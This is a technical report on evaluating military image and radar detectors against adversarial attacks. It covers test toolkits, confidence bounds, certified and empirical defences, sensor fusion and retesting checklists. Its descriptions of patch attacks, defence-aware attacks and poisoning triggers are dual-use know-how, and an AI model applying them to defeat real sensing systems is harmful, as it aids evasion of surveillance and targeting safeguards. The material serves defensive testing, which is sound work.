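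Getting access to the model and its data may be the biggest practical problem. Smith and colleagues at Sandia rate the training data, the evaluation data and the trained model as critical for testing adversarial attacks, meaning that a team can't do this testing satisfactorily without them. But Kitware describes test engineers who have to verify a model's performance without seeing the model or its training data. A team in that position can't run the white-box attack, and the system may look robust only because the testers knew less than a determined opponent would. The buyer should secure access in the contract, before the developer has any reason to refuse.

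The Sandia paper presents the method as an initial process and describes no assessment that used it. Its scoring guide lists defences against adversarial attacks as one condition for a low-risk rating, but does not require those defences to survive an adaptive attack. A team that uses the guide should add that requirement.

### The tools and their condition in 2026

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source Python library that computes attacks and applies defences. DARPA (2021) was working to make it a definitive standard. Armory uses ART's attacks and adds datasets, models and declared limits, so different teams can run the same test. HEART packages a selection of ART's methods for military testers and sorts them by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of perturbation they use, and how much access they need.

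HEART and NRTK belong to the Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of libraries with common interfaces. CDAO says JATIC is only for testing AI models, starting with image classifiers and detectors. In CDAO's framework, integration with other equipment, use by operators and realistic missions are separate levels of testing. The tools can therefore help with the digital attacks and sensor simulation, but not with the test flights or operator trials.

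Package listings show how current the tools are. ART is listed on pepy.tech as *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, Armory on Ecosyste.ms and depscope as *armory-library*, HEART on piwheels as *heart-library*, and NRTK on depscope as *nrtk*.

| Tool | Latest version found | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 1.20.1, July 2025 | Usable, with an unrepaired security flaw in one component |
| Original Armory | 0.19.2 | Retired for general use |
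| armory-library | 24.6.1, June 2024 | Apparently dormant |
| HEART | 0.7.0, July 2025 | Unclear, because the listing ends that month |
| NRTK | 1.0.2, April 2026 | Maintained |

Two Six Labs' *armory-testbed* page reserves the original Armory for participants in DARPA's programme and directs everyone else to armory-library. The page describes armory-library as under active development, but it has had no release since June 2024, which suggests it isn't. Armory's scenarios are still useful examples of how to specify an attacker's limits, but a new project shouldn't depend on the software without someone to maintain it. ART is better maintained. OpenTrain, which tracks research code, shows changes to it as late as December 2025, and according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, that version added support for YOLO detectors from version 8 onwards.

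Test software can also produce a false result. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.2* describes a fault in ART's interface to detectors built with PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. Each time ART calculated the loss, it slightly altered some of the model's parameters. This made the gradients inaccurate, which could weaken an attack, and gradually changed the model being tested. Version 1.19.2 fixed the fault, but teams should be wary of detector results from earlier versions. As a precaution, a team can run the same clean images before and after an attack and confirm that the scores haven't changed. Where possible, it can also repeat the attack in another library, such as SecML-Torch, which has its own version of PGD and can call two other attack libraries.

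The security flaw affects ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. A malicious model file can run an attacker's code when the component loads it, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) still listed no fixed version in July 2026. A team that receives model files from outside developers should open them on an isolated machine.

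In March 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the office that oversees US intelligence agencies had asked companies for an "evaluation harness" to test AI products from outside vendors. The project is called MYSTIC DEPOT.

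## What can be bounded, by statistics or by proof?

Statistics can put an upper limit on how often an attack works in cases the test team didn't try, as long as those cases resemble the sampled ones. A proof can show that no perturbation within a stated set changes the model's output on a given image, which researchers call certified robustness. A physical attacker can break these assumptions by using an attack unlike those sampled or a perturbation outside the stated set.

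### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a system resists an attack in each of 300 independent trials. The same calculation that gave the 13.3% limit for the decal by Shrestha and colleagues applies here. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

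Now suppose that the 300 trials are video frames from ten passes of a drone, 30 frames to a pass. Because failures cluster within a pass, these frames are worth fewer than 300 independent trials. Let v be the variance of one frame's result, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let ρ be the correlation between two frames of the same pass. The number of failures in a pass of m frames then has this variance:

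mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The bracketed term is the factor by which correlation between frames inflates the variance, and it equals 1 when the frames are independent. Dividing the number of frames by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With 30 frames per pass and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 15.5, so the 300 frames count as 300 / 15.5 = 19.4 trials. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/19.4), or about 14%.

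This is an approximation because it matches the variance of the results, not the exact chance of seeing no failures. It works well if failures come in long runs. Ten clean passes put the share of bad passes below 26%. If a little over half the frames in a bad pass fail, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, at most 15% of all frames fail.

Doubling the frame rate to 60 frames per pass barely changes the limit, which stays at 14% if the correlation is the same, whereas flying 20 passes instead of ten lowers it to about 7%. A team that has seen no failures also can't estimate how strongly failures correlate, so it has to take that figure from other trials or assume the worst case. The safe choice is to count each pass as one trial and report a limit of 26%.

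The same calculation gives the number of passes needed to test a requirement. The hypothetical base in the previous section allows its drone system to miss the tracking deadline in at most 10% of passes. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 29 passes without a failure, or 61 with no more than two. In the invented results, the system failed in 2 of 32 passes (6%) with a clean roof. The upper limit is 18%, so the trial did not show that the system met the requirement even without an attack.

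### What a statistical bound leaves out

The calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source as the trials, but an opponent chooses the attack. Suppose the team prints 300 patches, each from a different random start of one optimiser, and none works. Fewer than 1% of that optimiser's patches should then work in those conditions. But if the true rate is 0.5%, an opponent with a copy of the detector could try 1,000 patches, expect about five to succeed, and print only those.

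The bound does not cover attacks other than the one tested, and any of those could succeed every time. For example, Mei and colleagues' FGSM test would not have bounded the damage from AutoAttack, however many images they had included.

The system may also change. A retrained detector has new parameters, so the old trials no longer bound its failure rate. The Department of Defense lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests of AI. Its guidebook recommends formal (mathematically rigorous) methods as a complement to physical testing.

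### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a provable guarantee. It works in five steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common label.
4. Calculate a lower confidence bound, p, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
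5. If p is above one half, certify the label against every perturbation whose Euclidean length is less than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a share of the area under the bell curve into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the area lies below that point. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that this radius is correct and that no larger one can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

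The radius can be derived by treating the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the image. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud by the length of δ. We know only that at least a share p of the original cloud gets the label, say "airfield". The worst case is the arrangement of labels that loses the most airfield points when the cloud moves. Cohen and colleagues show that in this arrangement a flat boundary runs at right angles to the movement, with every airfield point on the side the cloud moves away from.

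Along the direction of movement, the cloud is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A share p of the cloud lies behind the boundary, so the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of the centre. "Airfield" remains the majority label until the centre reaches the boundary, which happens when the length of δ equals σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Any other arrangement of labels loses fewer "airfield" points, so the guarantee holds for any network inside the classifier.

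Suppose σ is 0.25 on the 0–1 brightness scale and about 916 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. The lower bound on p is then 0.9 at 95% confidence, and the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single value by up to 82 grey levels. If they spread the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, each value could change by only 0.32 / √150,528 = 0.0008, or about 0.2 grey levels.

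The noisy copies are independent trials because the software draws the noise itself. The certificate still has a small chance of being wrong, and large radii take a lot of computation. If all 1,000 copies agree, p is 0.997 and the radius is 0.69. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius grows only to 1.0.

Using more noise also enlarges the radius, but it makes the copies harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model both labels correctly and certifies, was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as the noise increased. They point out that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears. That probably helps less with satellite scenes, where a larger picture doesn't make a car any larger.

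A patch is far outside these limits. If it covers 2% of a 224 by 224 colour image and changes each value there by 0.5, its length is √(3,011 × 0.25), or about 27, which is 86 times the radius in the example. Certifying against it with p at 0.9 would require noise with a σ of 21, or 21 times the full range from black to white.

### Certificates that need no sampling

Another way to certify against faint noise is to limit how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. If a network's Lipschitz constant is K, a perturbation of length d cannot change its score by more than K × d. For example, a two-class model might label an image "airfield" whenever its score is above zero. If the score is 0.8 and K is 1, no perturbation shorter than 0.8 can change the label.

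Multiplying the layers' constants gives a limit for the whole network, but the limit is usually too large to be useful. If each of thirty layers could double a difference, the product would be about a billion. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the product at 1 by building the network only from operations that never enlarge a difference, such as rotations and shifts.

Their largest model, with two billion parameters, certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, against 14.2% for the earlier model of this kind in their comparison. Its ordinary accuracy is 41.0%. A version trained for a radius of 0.14 certifies 41.2%, with an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. These certificates have no sampling error and don't need thousands of noisy copies, but the 2019 smoothing result at a radius of 1 was considerably higher, at 37%.

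Either guarantee would require a buyer to give up a lot of accuracy. It would protect only against changes much fainter than those van Lier and colleagues made to their infrared video, and it would apply to the label of a whole image, whereas most overhead systems have to find objects.

### Certificates against patches

Certificates against patches assume a different set of perturbations. The attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only within one square. The defender knows the square's maximum size but not its location.

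The usual method covers parts of the image with blank masks, which overlap so that every possible patch falls completely under at least one mask. A patch 32 pixels wide takes up 2% of a 224 by 224 image, and 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough to cover every position. Testers run the classifier on a clean image with every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 runs in all. If the label is right every time, they can certify the image.

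If an attacker then adds a patch to that image, one of the masks will hide it, leaving a picture identical to the clean image under the same mask. Its label is therefore right, and stays right whatever second mask the software adds. A mask that misses the patch may produce a wrong label, but adding a second mask that hides the patch will correct it. The software therefore looks for a first mask whose label no second mask changes, because that label must be right.

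PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, works in this way. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.9%. It loses much less accuracy than smoothing does. The paper reports that its own method certifies 75.5% and takes less computation because it needs only one round of masks.

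The higher figure, 75.5%, is less secure. Lyu and colleagues prove that exactly k of their masks can be made to cover any patch, but they don't prove that their rule for choosing the label always works. If the masked copies disagree, the rule returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the most common label if there is none. Suppose that six of 100 masks hide the patch, and the patch fools the classifier in 93 of the other 94 copies. The right label then appears seven times instead of six, so the rule returns the wrong label because it is the most common. Until someone closes this gap, the 75.5% is better treated as unproven.

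The percentages above come from clean test images, but once the system is in use, the operator doesn't know whether the image on her screen is clean. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *MRCert* that the two-mask check can never certify an image if a patch in it has already fooled the classifier. One mask hides the patch and restores the original label, which differs from the label of the patched image, so the copies can't all agree. The software may recover the right label, but it can't prove to the operator that it has done so.

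MRCert deals with this by using up to four masks at a time. The researchers attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches. Of the images that were misclassified as a result, MRCert corrected and certified 35.1% with patches 16 pixels wide and 24.8% with patches 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, an earlier masking method, corrected and certified none. Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took MRCert 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds an image. At that rate, a satellite scene cut into 400 tiles of the same size would take 16 minutes.

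The certificate assumes a single patch no larger than the stated size. Zhou and colleagues found that the two earlier methods they tested could not certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a 32-pixel patch is 9.6 metres wide, so the certificate would cover a small painted roof but not the 30-metre squares that Czaja and colleagues added to satellite scenes.

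### What a patch certificate means for a detector

A detector draws many boxes, so there is no single label for the masked copies to agree on. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists ObjectSeeker, a 2023 method that uses masking to certify detectors against hiding attacks. In outline, the method runs the detector on every masked copy and pools the boxes. If at least one mask hides the patch but leaves enough of the object visible for the detector to find it in the clean image, the detector will also find it in the attacked image under the same mask.

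Pooling boxes in this way guarantees that the object gets a box. It doesn't prevent the patch from causing false detections, because any false box from a copy where the patch is visible also enters the pool. The guarantee also may not cover the box's exact position or label, unless the certificate checks them separately. A system that must keep false alarms below a limit would need a second guarantee.

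Small objects make masking difficult. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, an A0 roof patch covers about 4 by 3 pixels of a car that covers 15 by 6. A mask of 8 by 8 pixels could hide more than half the car, and the detector would have to find it from the rest. Covering every possible patch in a tile of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would also take about 33,400 runs, one for each mask position, or 28 minutes at 20 runs a second. Larger masks need fewer runs, but they may hide the whole car.

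*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defences for detectors. The certified defences it covers have the same restrictions as certified defences for classifiers. They require strict assumptions about the attacker, and the defender has to specify the size and number of patches in advance. The three ground strips that Du and colleagues laid around a car would violate the assumption of a single patch, and one mask large enough to cover all three would also cover the car.

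### Verifying the network itself

Formal verification treats a trained network as a system of equations and checks whether any permitted input can produce a wrong output. This is hard for most image networks because they contain many units that replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose a toy network has the output r(x) + r(−x), where r is such a unit and x can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

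A relaxed method calculates limits for each part separately. Both r(x) and r(−x) lie between 0 and 1, so the method can only limit their sum to at most 2, which is too loose to show whether the property holds. An exact method considers positive and negative x separately. If x is positive, r(−x) is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, r(x) is zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, and the property holds.

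A correctly implemented relaxed method never certifies a network that isn't robust, but it may fail to certify one that is. An exact method always reaches an answer given enough time, but each unit in the network can double the number of cases to check. Modern tools combine the two by calculating bounds first and splitting into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

In 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Progress since then is easiest to follow in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 sets of problems, and the largest image classifier among them has 138 million parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026)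 covers the next round, held in Lisbon, which again compared tools by speed and by the size of network they can handle.

The number of parameters exaggerates what the tools can do. The competition sets problems that the tools may not solve. Some of the problems for the 138-million-parameter network allow the attacker to change only one pixel, which is much easier to check than a change to all 150,528 values. The two vision transformers, a more recent kind of network, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. They label images 32 pixels square with about 60% accuracy, and the permitted change is a single grey level.

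One set of problems uses a cut-down version of the YOLOv2 detector that takes images 52 pixels square and produces 845 candidate boxes. The tool has to prove that, for any permitted change to the image, at least one box still detects the object with enough confidence. A defender would want this property against a hiding attack, but at 30 centimetres per pixel, an image of that size would cover less than 16 metres of ground on each side.

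Verification software can also contain bugs, so the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They also include networks with known flaws that are hard to find with ordinary attacks. A tool that "proves" one of these networks safe has a bug. An organisation that relies on a proof should check it with a second tool.

A more promising idea for physical scenes is to limit what can vary. In one set of problems, a network that generates runway images feeds a second network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The pair has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. A tool can check every image the generator can produce, instead of every possible change to the pixels. However, the proof is only as good as the generator. A patch also has many more than four free values, and even the most restricted decals that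 Shrestha and colleagues computed had 378.

### Which guarantee fits which attacker

Each method answers a specific threat model, so the team has to choose the threat model before it looks for a guarantee.

| What the attacker can do | Suitable guarantee | What lies outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the attacks the team tried, in the conditions it tried | Confidence bound | New attacks, new conditions, a retrained model |
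| Edit the file, with a limit on the total length of the change | Smoothing or a limited Lipschitz constant | Patches, computed fog, larger changes |
| Edit the file, with a limit on the change to each value | Formal verification | Networks and images too large for the tools |
| Change anything within one region of known size | Masking certificate | Larger or additional patches, and objects that the mask hides |
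| Change the scene in any way that is practical | None | |

A proof applies only to particular images. A certified accuracy of 62% is measured on a test set, so it is only a statistical estimate of the figure for next year's images. A certificate also shows only that the attack can't change the label. If the model mistakes a missile site for a farm in the clean image, the label "farm" can still be certified.

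The last row of the table has no guarantee because a proof needs a defined set of perturbations. An opponent on the ground can paint a roof, lay out tyres, park under a tree or wait for fog, and nobody has a complete list of these options. Physical changes also affect pixels outside the region the opponent alters. A bright object can cast glare on nearby pixels, compression blends a patch into its surroundings, and a corner reflector can leave streaks across a radar image.

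Some physical changes also remove the information the detector needs. If a tarpaulin completely covers a launcher, the image may be the same as one of a tarpaulin over a truck. No detector can classify both correctly from that image alone, so no proof about the network could guarantee that it will find the launcher.

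## Which defences hold up when testers attack them?

No certificate, or mathematical guarantee, covers an opponent who can paint a roof or lay out tyres. Defences against such an opponent are supported only by experiments, in which researchers attack the defended model and measure how accurate it remains. The result depends on how hard they try, so a fair test needs an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat that particular defence. It also needs a score on unaltered images, to show how much accuracy the defence sacrifices when nobody is attacking.

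Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021) is an early trial on overhead images. The table gives a detector's mAP on 100 test images, with and without a defence. Masked PGD is ordinary PGD confined to a square, and Robust DPatch is another way of computing a patch.

| Attack and patch width | Undefended mAP | Defended mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.284 | 0.232 |
| Masked PGD, 50 pixels | 0.142 | 0.139 |
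| Masked PGD, 75 pixels | 0.071 | 0.094 |
| Masked PGD, 100 pixels | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Robust DPatch, 50 pixels | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Robust DPatch, 75 pixels | 0.184 | 0.146 |
| Robust DPatch, 100 pixels | 0.173 | 0.165 |

The defence lowered clean mAP by 18% and did worse than no defence in four of the six attacks. Its largest gain was 0.023, which could be chance with so few images. Relative losses alone would make the defence look better. Under the 75-pixel PGD patch, the undefended detector lost 75% of its mAP and the defended one lost 59%, partly because the defended detector started from a lower mAP. Armory doesn't name the defence, so the result isn't evidence against any particular method.

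### Training on altered images

In adversarial training, the software attacks the current version of the network at each step, then adjusts the parameters so that the network gets the attacked image right. The 2026 *ARMOR* paper on radar target recognition calls this method particularly effective but notes that it often needs a wider or deeper network, which takes more computation per image. The extra computation is a problem on aircraft. Chen and Chu (2024) point out in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* that aircraft carry limited computing equipment and therefore use lighter models, which they consider more vulnerable.

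The *ARMOR* paper on aerial images mainly uses a dataset from the side street that Du and colleagues filmed, which has only 780 labelled training images. Adversarial training on so few images was unstable and gave bad results in every setting, so the researchers used a less demanding substitute. They first trained the detector on the site's images in the ordinary way. Then they blacked out everything outside the labelled boxes and put a patch of random pixels on each car. Finally, they added the complete images back so that the detector would learn not to report the background as cars.

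The table gives the average objectness of the cars in 63 test images. The other defences include a patch filter, JPEG compression and randomised smoothing.

| Detector | No patch | Patch computed on the undefended detector | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned, with or without another defence | 0.91–0.96 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.14–0.30 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

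Most of the improvement came from blacking out the background. Adding random patches to ordinary training raised objectness under the defence-aware attack from 0.14 to 0.25, and blacking out the background then raised it to 0.59. On drone images of a car park, ARMOR scored 0.71 under a defence-aware patch, compared with 0.43 for a fine-tuned detector.

The researchers tried five variations on their attack, and the strongest left an average score of 0.48, compared with the earlier 0.62. That is just below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the detector would probably miss many of the cars. The strongest attack started from random pixels, which shows that starting from a patch that already works on the undefended detector can produce a weaker patch. ARMOR still did better than the other defences, even though their test was easier. The researchers attacked them with a patch computed on the fine-tuned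 detector those defences shared, and a patch computed against each defence might lower their scores further.

Average precision doesn't reflect most of this damage because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The fine-tuned detector had an average precision of 0.95 but an average objectness of 0.14 when tested with the patch computed against it.

ARMOR also resisted a printed patch on a real car, scoring 0.75 against 0.38 for the fine-tuned detector. That patch was made to attack the undefended detector, so the trial did not test an adaptive attack. The defence's main drawback appeared only when the images changed. On motion-blurred images of palm-sized model cars without a patch, ARMOR scored 0.65, against 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector. The gap had been only 0.04 on the sharp street images.

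### Filtering and scrambling the input

A filter is meant to find and remove a patch before the detector processes the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares nine defences that have no proof of robustness, most of them filters, on street-level pictures of pedestrians. Averaged over 11 detectors, patches cut average precision for people to 31%, and the defences raised it to between 56% and 77%. PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet each reached about 76%, but PAD took about 30 seconds an image. At that rate, a satellite scene of 400 tiles would take more than three hours.

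Among the patch filters, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. In tests with printed patches, PAD removed the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches, which made the detector miss those people. Testers should therefore score the objects that the detector finds after filtering, not how well the filter outlines the patch.

Adaptive attacks got past several of the filters. An attacker could beat LGS, which looks for abrupt changes between pixels, by making the patch smoother. SAC, which uses a network to outline patches, was also easy to bypass. PAD held up much better, according to the benchmark because it uses a large segmentation model that makes gradients hard to use. PAD's result calls for caution, because an attack that doesn't use gradients might still succeed.

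PAD's results did not carry over well to aerial images. In the ARMOR experiments, it failed to keep cars above the detection threshold, even though the attacker had not designed the patch to defeat PAD. In one example, it masked only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car with the masked patch. The researchers suspect that smooth patches are harder to spot near cluttered areas such as construction sites.

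Filters that learn from example patches can also fail on new kinds of patch. With SAC, average precision was 4% against a pattern missing from the filter's training data. Retraining SAC on a much wider collection that still excluded the pattern raised this to 71%. Another filter, Adyolo, improved only from 18% to 22% on the same pattern. Varied training data can therefore help a lot, but testers need to hold back whole families of patches from training to find out whether it has.

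Zhang and colleagues at RAND instead shuffled the pixels in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy, then trained the CIFAR-10 classifier on the shuffled images. Attacks became much less effective, but the classifier's accuracy fell by 20%, because this kind of network looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels and shuffling breaks them up. Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy for the shuffled model under attack. The method also depends on keeping the pixel order secret. Shuffling loses no information, so an attacker who learned the order could shuffle an image, compute the perturbation and put the pixels back.

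For radar, *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) describes a defence that generates views of the target from other radar angles and combines the classifier's results. Under the strongest PGD attack in the comparison, accuracy was 94% with the defence in its best setting and 0% without it. With three false bright points in the image, accuracy was 86% with the defence and 31% without it. Clean accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, so the only drawback appears to be extra computing time. But these are standard attacks, and an attacker who knew about the defence could include the generated views in the optimisation. A tester would need to know the accuracy under that kind of attack before relying on the 94%. The defence is also untested against attacks like *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which bends a radar image slightly instead of adding noise and reportedly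 remains effective against defences.

### Spare models and several scales

An organisation that fears its model will be stolen could keep spares. Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which the defender splits the training data into equal parts, trains a model on each, and uses only one. If an attacker steals that model, the defender replaces it with a spare, and the attacker no longer has the parameters of the model in use.

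The spare models were weaker because each had less training data. When the attacker had no inside knowledge, a model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy, while three models each trained on a third of it kept 10% to 12%, about the level of random guessing. Training every spare on all the data would probably gain little, because withholding only the parameters from the attacker hardly weakened the attack in RAND's earlier experiment.

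Zhang and colleagues also recommend, but did not test, running separate models on the same image at several sizes. They argue that a patch is extremely unlikely to fool all the models, and that any disagreement between them could prompt a person to check the image.

The pixel counts give the idea some support. In a drone image with 2-centimetre pixels, a car covers 225 by 90 pixels and an A0 roof patch covers about 59 by 42. If software shrinks the image until each pixel covers 15 centimetres, the car still covers 30 by 12 pixels, but only about 8 by 6 are left for the patch's pattern. A detector trained at that scale might find the car, though the patch still hides an eighth of it, and cars that cover fewer pixels are harder to detect even without a patch.

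An attacker who expects several models can also compute one patch against all of them, much as Fu and colleagues did with five image encoders. Testers should run this attack. Testing each model with its own patch would make the combination look safer than it is, because there is no reason to expect a patch designed for one scale to work at the others.

### Does a second sensor protect the first?

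Armory's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation* tests a classifier that receives an optical and a radar image of the same scene. Accuracy on 1,000 scenes was 0.583 without an attack and 0.00 with a patch on 5% of either image. A defended version fell from 0.556 to 0.00. These results seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who argue that combining sensors would probably defeat adversarial attacks because a printed patch over a target would not fool radar or a system that intercepts radio signals.

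This is partly because Armory's attacks are digital. The attacker can write any values into the radar file, which nobody can do with printed paper. RAND limits its claim to opponents "without a digital injection method", so the claim does not cover the attack on the radar image.

The attack on the optical image is a more serious challenge, because the classifier got every scene wrong even though the radar image was intact. A patch can therefore fool the network that combines the two inputs without affecting the radar. In principle, a physical pattern could do this too, although a square one would have to be 67 metres wide to cover 5% of a scene 300 metres across.

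It matters where the system combines its inputs. Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested two designs in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*. Early fusion stacks the images before the network processes them, while late fusion processes them separately and combines the results near the end. In both designs, one network still makes the final decision from all the inputs. RAND has a different design in mind, in which each sensor has its own complete model and a separate system compares their detections.

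Suppose a joint network scores the evidence for a launcher as 2 points from the optical image and 3 from the radar, and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. If a patch pushes the optical score down to −20, the total falls to −17 and the network misses the launcher, even though the radar score is still 3. With two separate models, the optical model would miss the launcher but the radar model would still report it.

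Other experiments show that a joint network can fail when only one of its inputs is attacked. Yu, Lee and colleagues found this in a network that combines visible and thermal images (*Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, 2020). *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports the same weakness in several tasks, even where the clean inputs outnumbered the attacked one. Fusion doesn't prevent poisoning either. Bishoff and colleagues tampered with 10% of the training images for networks that use visible and near-infrared bands, and the backdoor triggers they planted worked over 90% of the time with both early and late fusion.

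RAND's statement that attacks are limited to one type of sensor is also out of date. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a single patch that fools visible and infrared detectors, with success rates of 73% and 69%. It works through its shape, which both cameras can record. *CDUPatch* (2025) and *MEC-Patch* (2026) attack the same two types of sensor. None of the three patches targets radar, so RAND's example of a printed patch still holds. But a thermal camera gives less independent protection than radar does. The review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) concludes that testers should measure the sensors together instead of one at a time.

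Even with separate models, the protection depends on the rule that combines their outputs. In an invented example, an optical model finds a launcher 90% of the time, a radar model 80% and a radio model 50%. Each gives a false alarm on 2% of empty tiles, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for reporting a launcher | Found, no attack | Found, optical model blinded | False alarms per 1,000 empty tiles |
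|---|---|---|---|
| At least two models agree | 85% | 40% | 1 |
| Any one model is enough | 99% | 90% | 59 |

A majority vote keeps false alarms low but loses more than half its detections when an attacker blinds one sensor. Reporting every detection is much more robust but gives the analyst about 50 times as many false alarms to check.

### How fusion failed without an attacker

Real sensor errors are often not independent. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Zhang and colleagues analyse the crash using the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

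In the 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each change deleted the record of her earlier positions. When the software classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. It therefore never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact.

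Zhang and colleagues infer that the software relied on each sensor's detections as they arrived and did not fuse them. A majority vote might not have helped, because two of the three sensors failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. They recommend a system that keeps a list of objects and matches each new detection to it, regardless of the detection's label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to the NTSB, the change would have prevented the collision.

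An attacker could exploit the same flaw without hiding anything, since a patch that makes a vehicle's label switch between "truck" and "building" might break its track. A test team can check for this with little effort by changing some labels in recorded detections, or removing one sensor's data for a few seconds, and seeing whether the track continues.

### Screening and human review

The Institute for Defense Analyses benchmark showed that software that screens for altered images has trouble with the faintest changes and with new variants. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning-Based Overhead Imaging* (Braun, Reisman and colleagues, 2022) compared three defences, which were checking the result against outside information about activity at the site, looking for unusual values inside the network, and using training methods inspired by biological vision. The training methods worked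 best, with improvements of up to 34.6% over ordinary data augmentation, but this best-case figure doesn't show how they would fare against an adaptive attack. Checking against outside information has a separate advantage, because an intruder who edits an image may have no control over other evidence, such as radio traffic from the site.

In RAND's scenario, human reviewers confirm positive detections. To catch hidden vehicles, analysts also have to open some tiles in which the detector found nothing. If they open a random 1%, they have a 1% chance of opening the tile with a hidden launcher on each satellite pass. After 100 passes over a fixed site, they have a 63% chance of having opened its tile at least once. Random checks are therefore useful against a construction project that lasts for years but nearly useless against a vehicle that leaves the next day. Choosing tiles where sensors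 disagree would be better than choosing them at random.

An analyst who opens the image tile may still miss an attack. *VFACamou* (2026) describes wearable camouflage designed to fool both people and detectors in drone images, and reports that it greatly reduces detection rates while blending in with its surroundings. A trial of human review should include patterns like this, because a trial using only brightly coloured patches, which any analyst would notice, would be too easy.

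### What to test again after a change

Zhang and colleagues describe updating a model against a known attack as often trivial, and their radar detector did recover almost fully after retraining on reflectors. But the opponent can change the attack too. After adding a defence or retraining a model, a test team should repeat at least these steps:

1. Measure recall for each class and false boxes per image without an attack, including in blur, haze and other conditions missing from the training data. Scores may have shifted, so the team should also check the detection threshold.
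2. Repeat the random and plain control patches, since a filter may remove a busy pattern but leave a grey one.
3. Compute new attacks against the complete defended system, some from the old patch and some from random starts.
4. Try families of patches that the developer did not use in training.
5. Attack each sensor alone, then all the sensors that the threat model lets the opponent reach.
6. Time the whole system on the computer that will run it.

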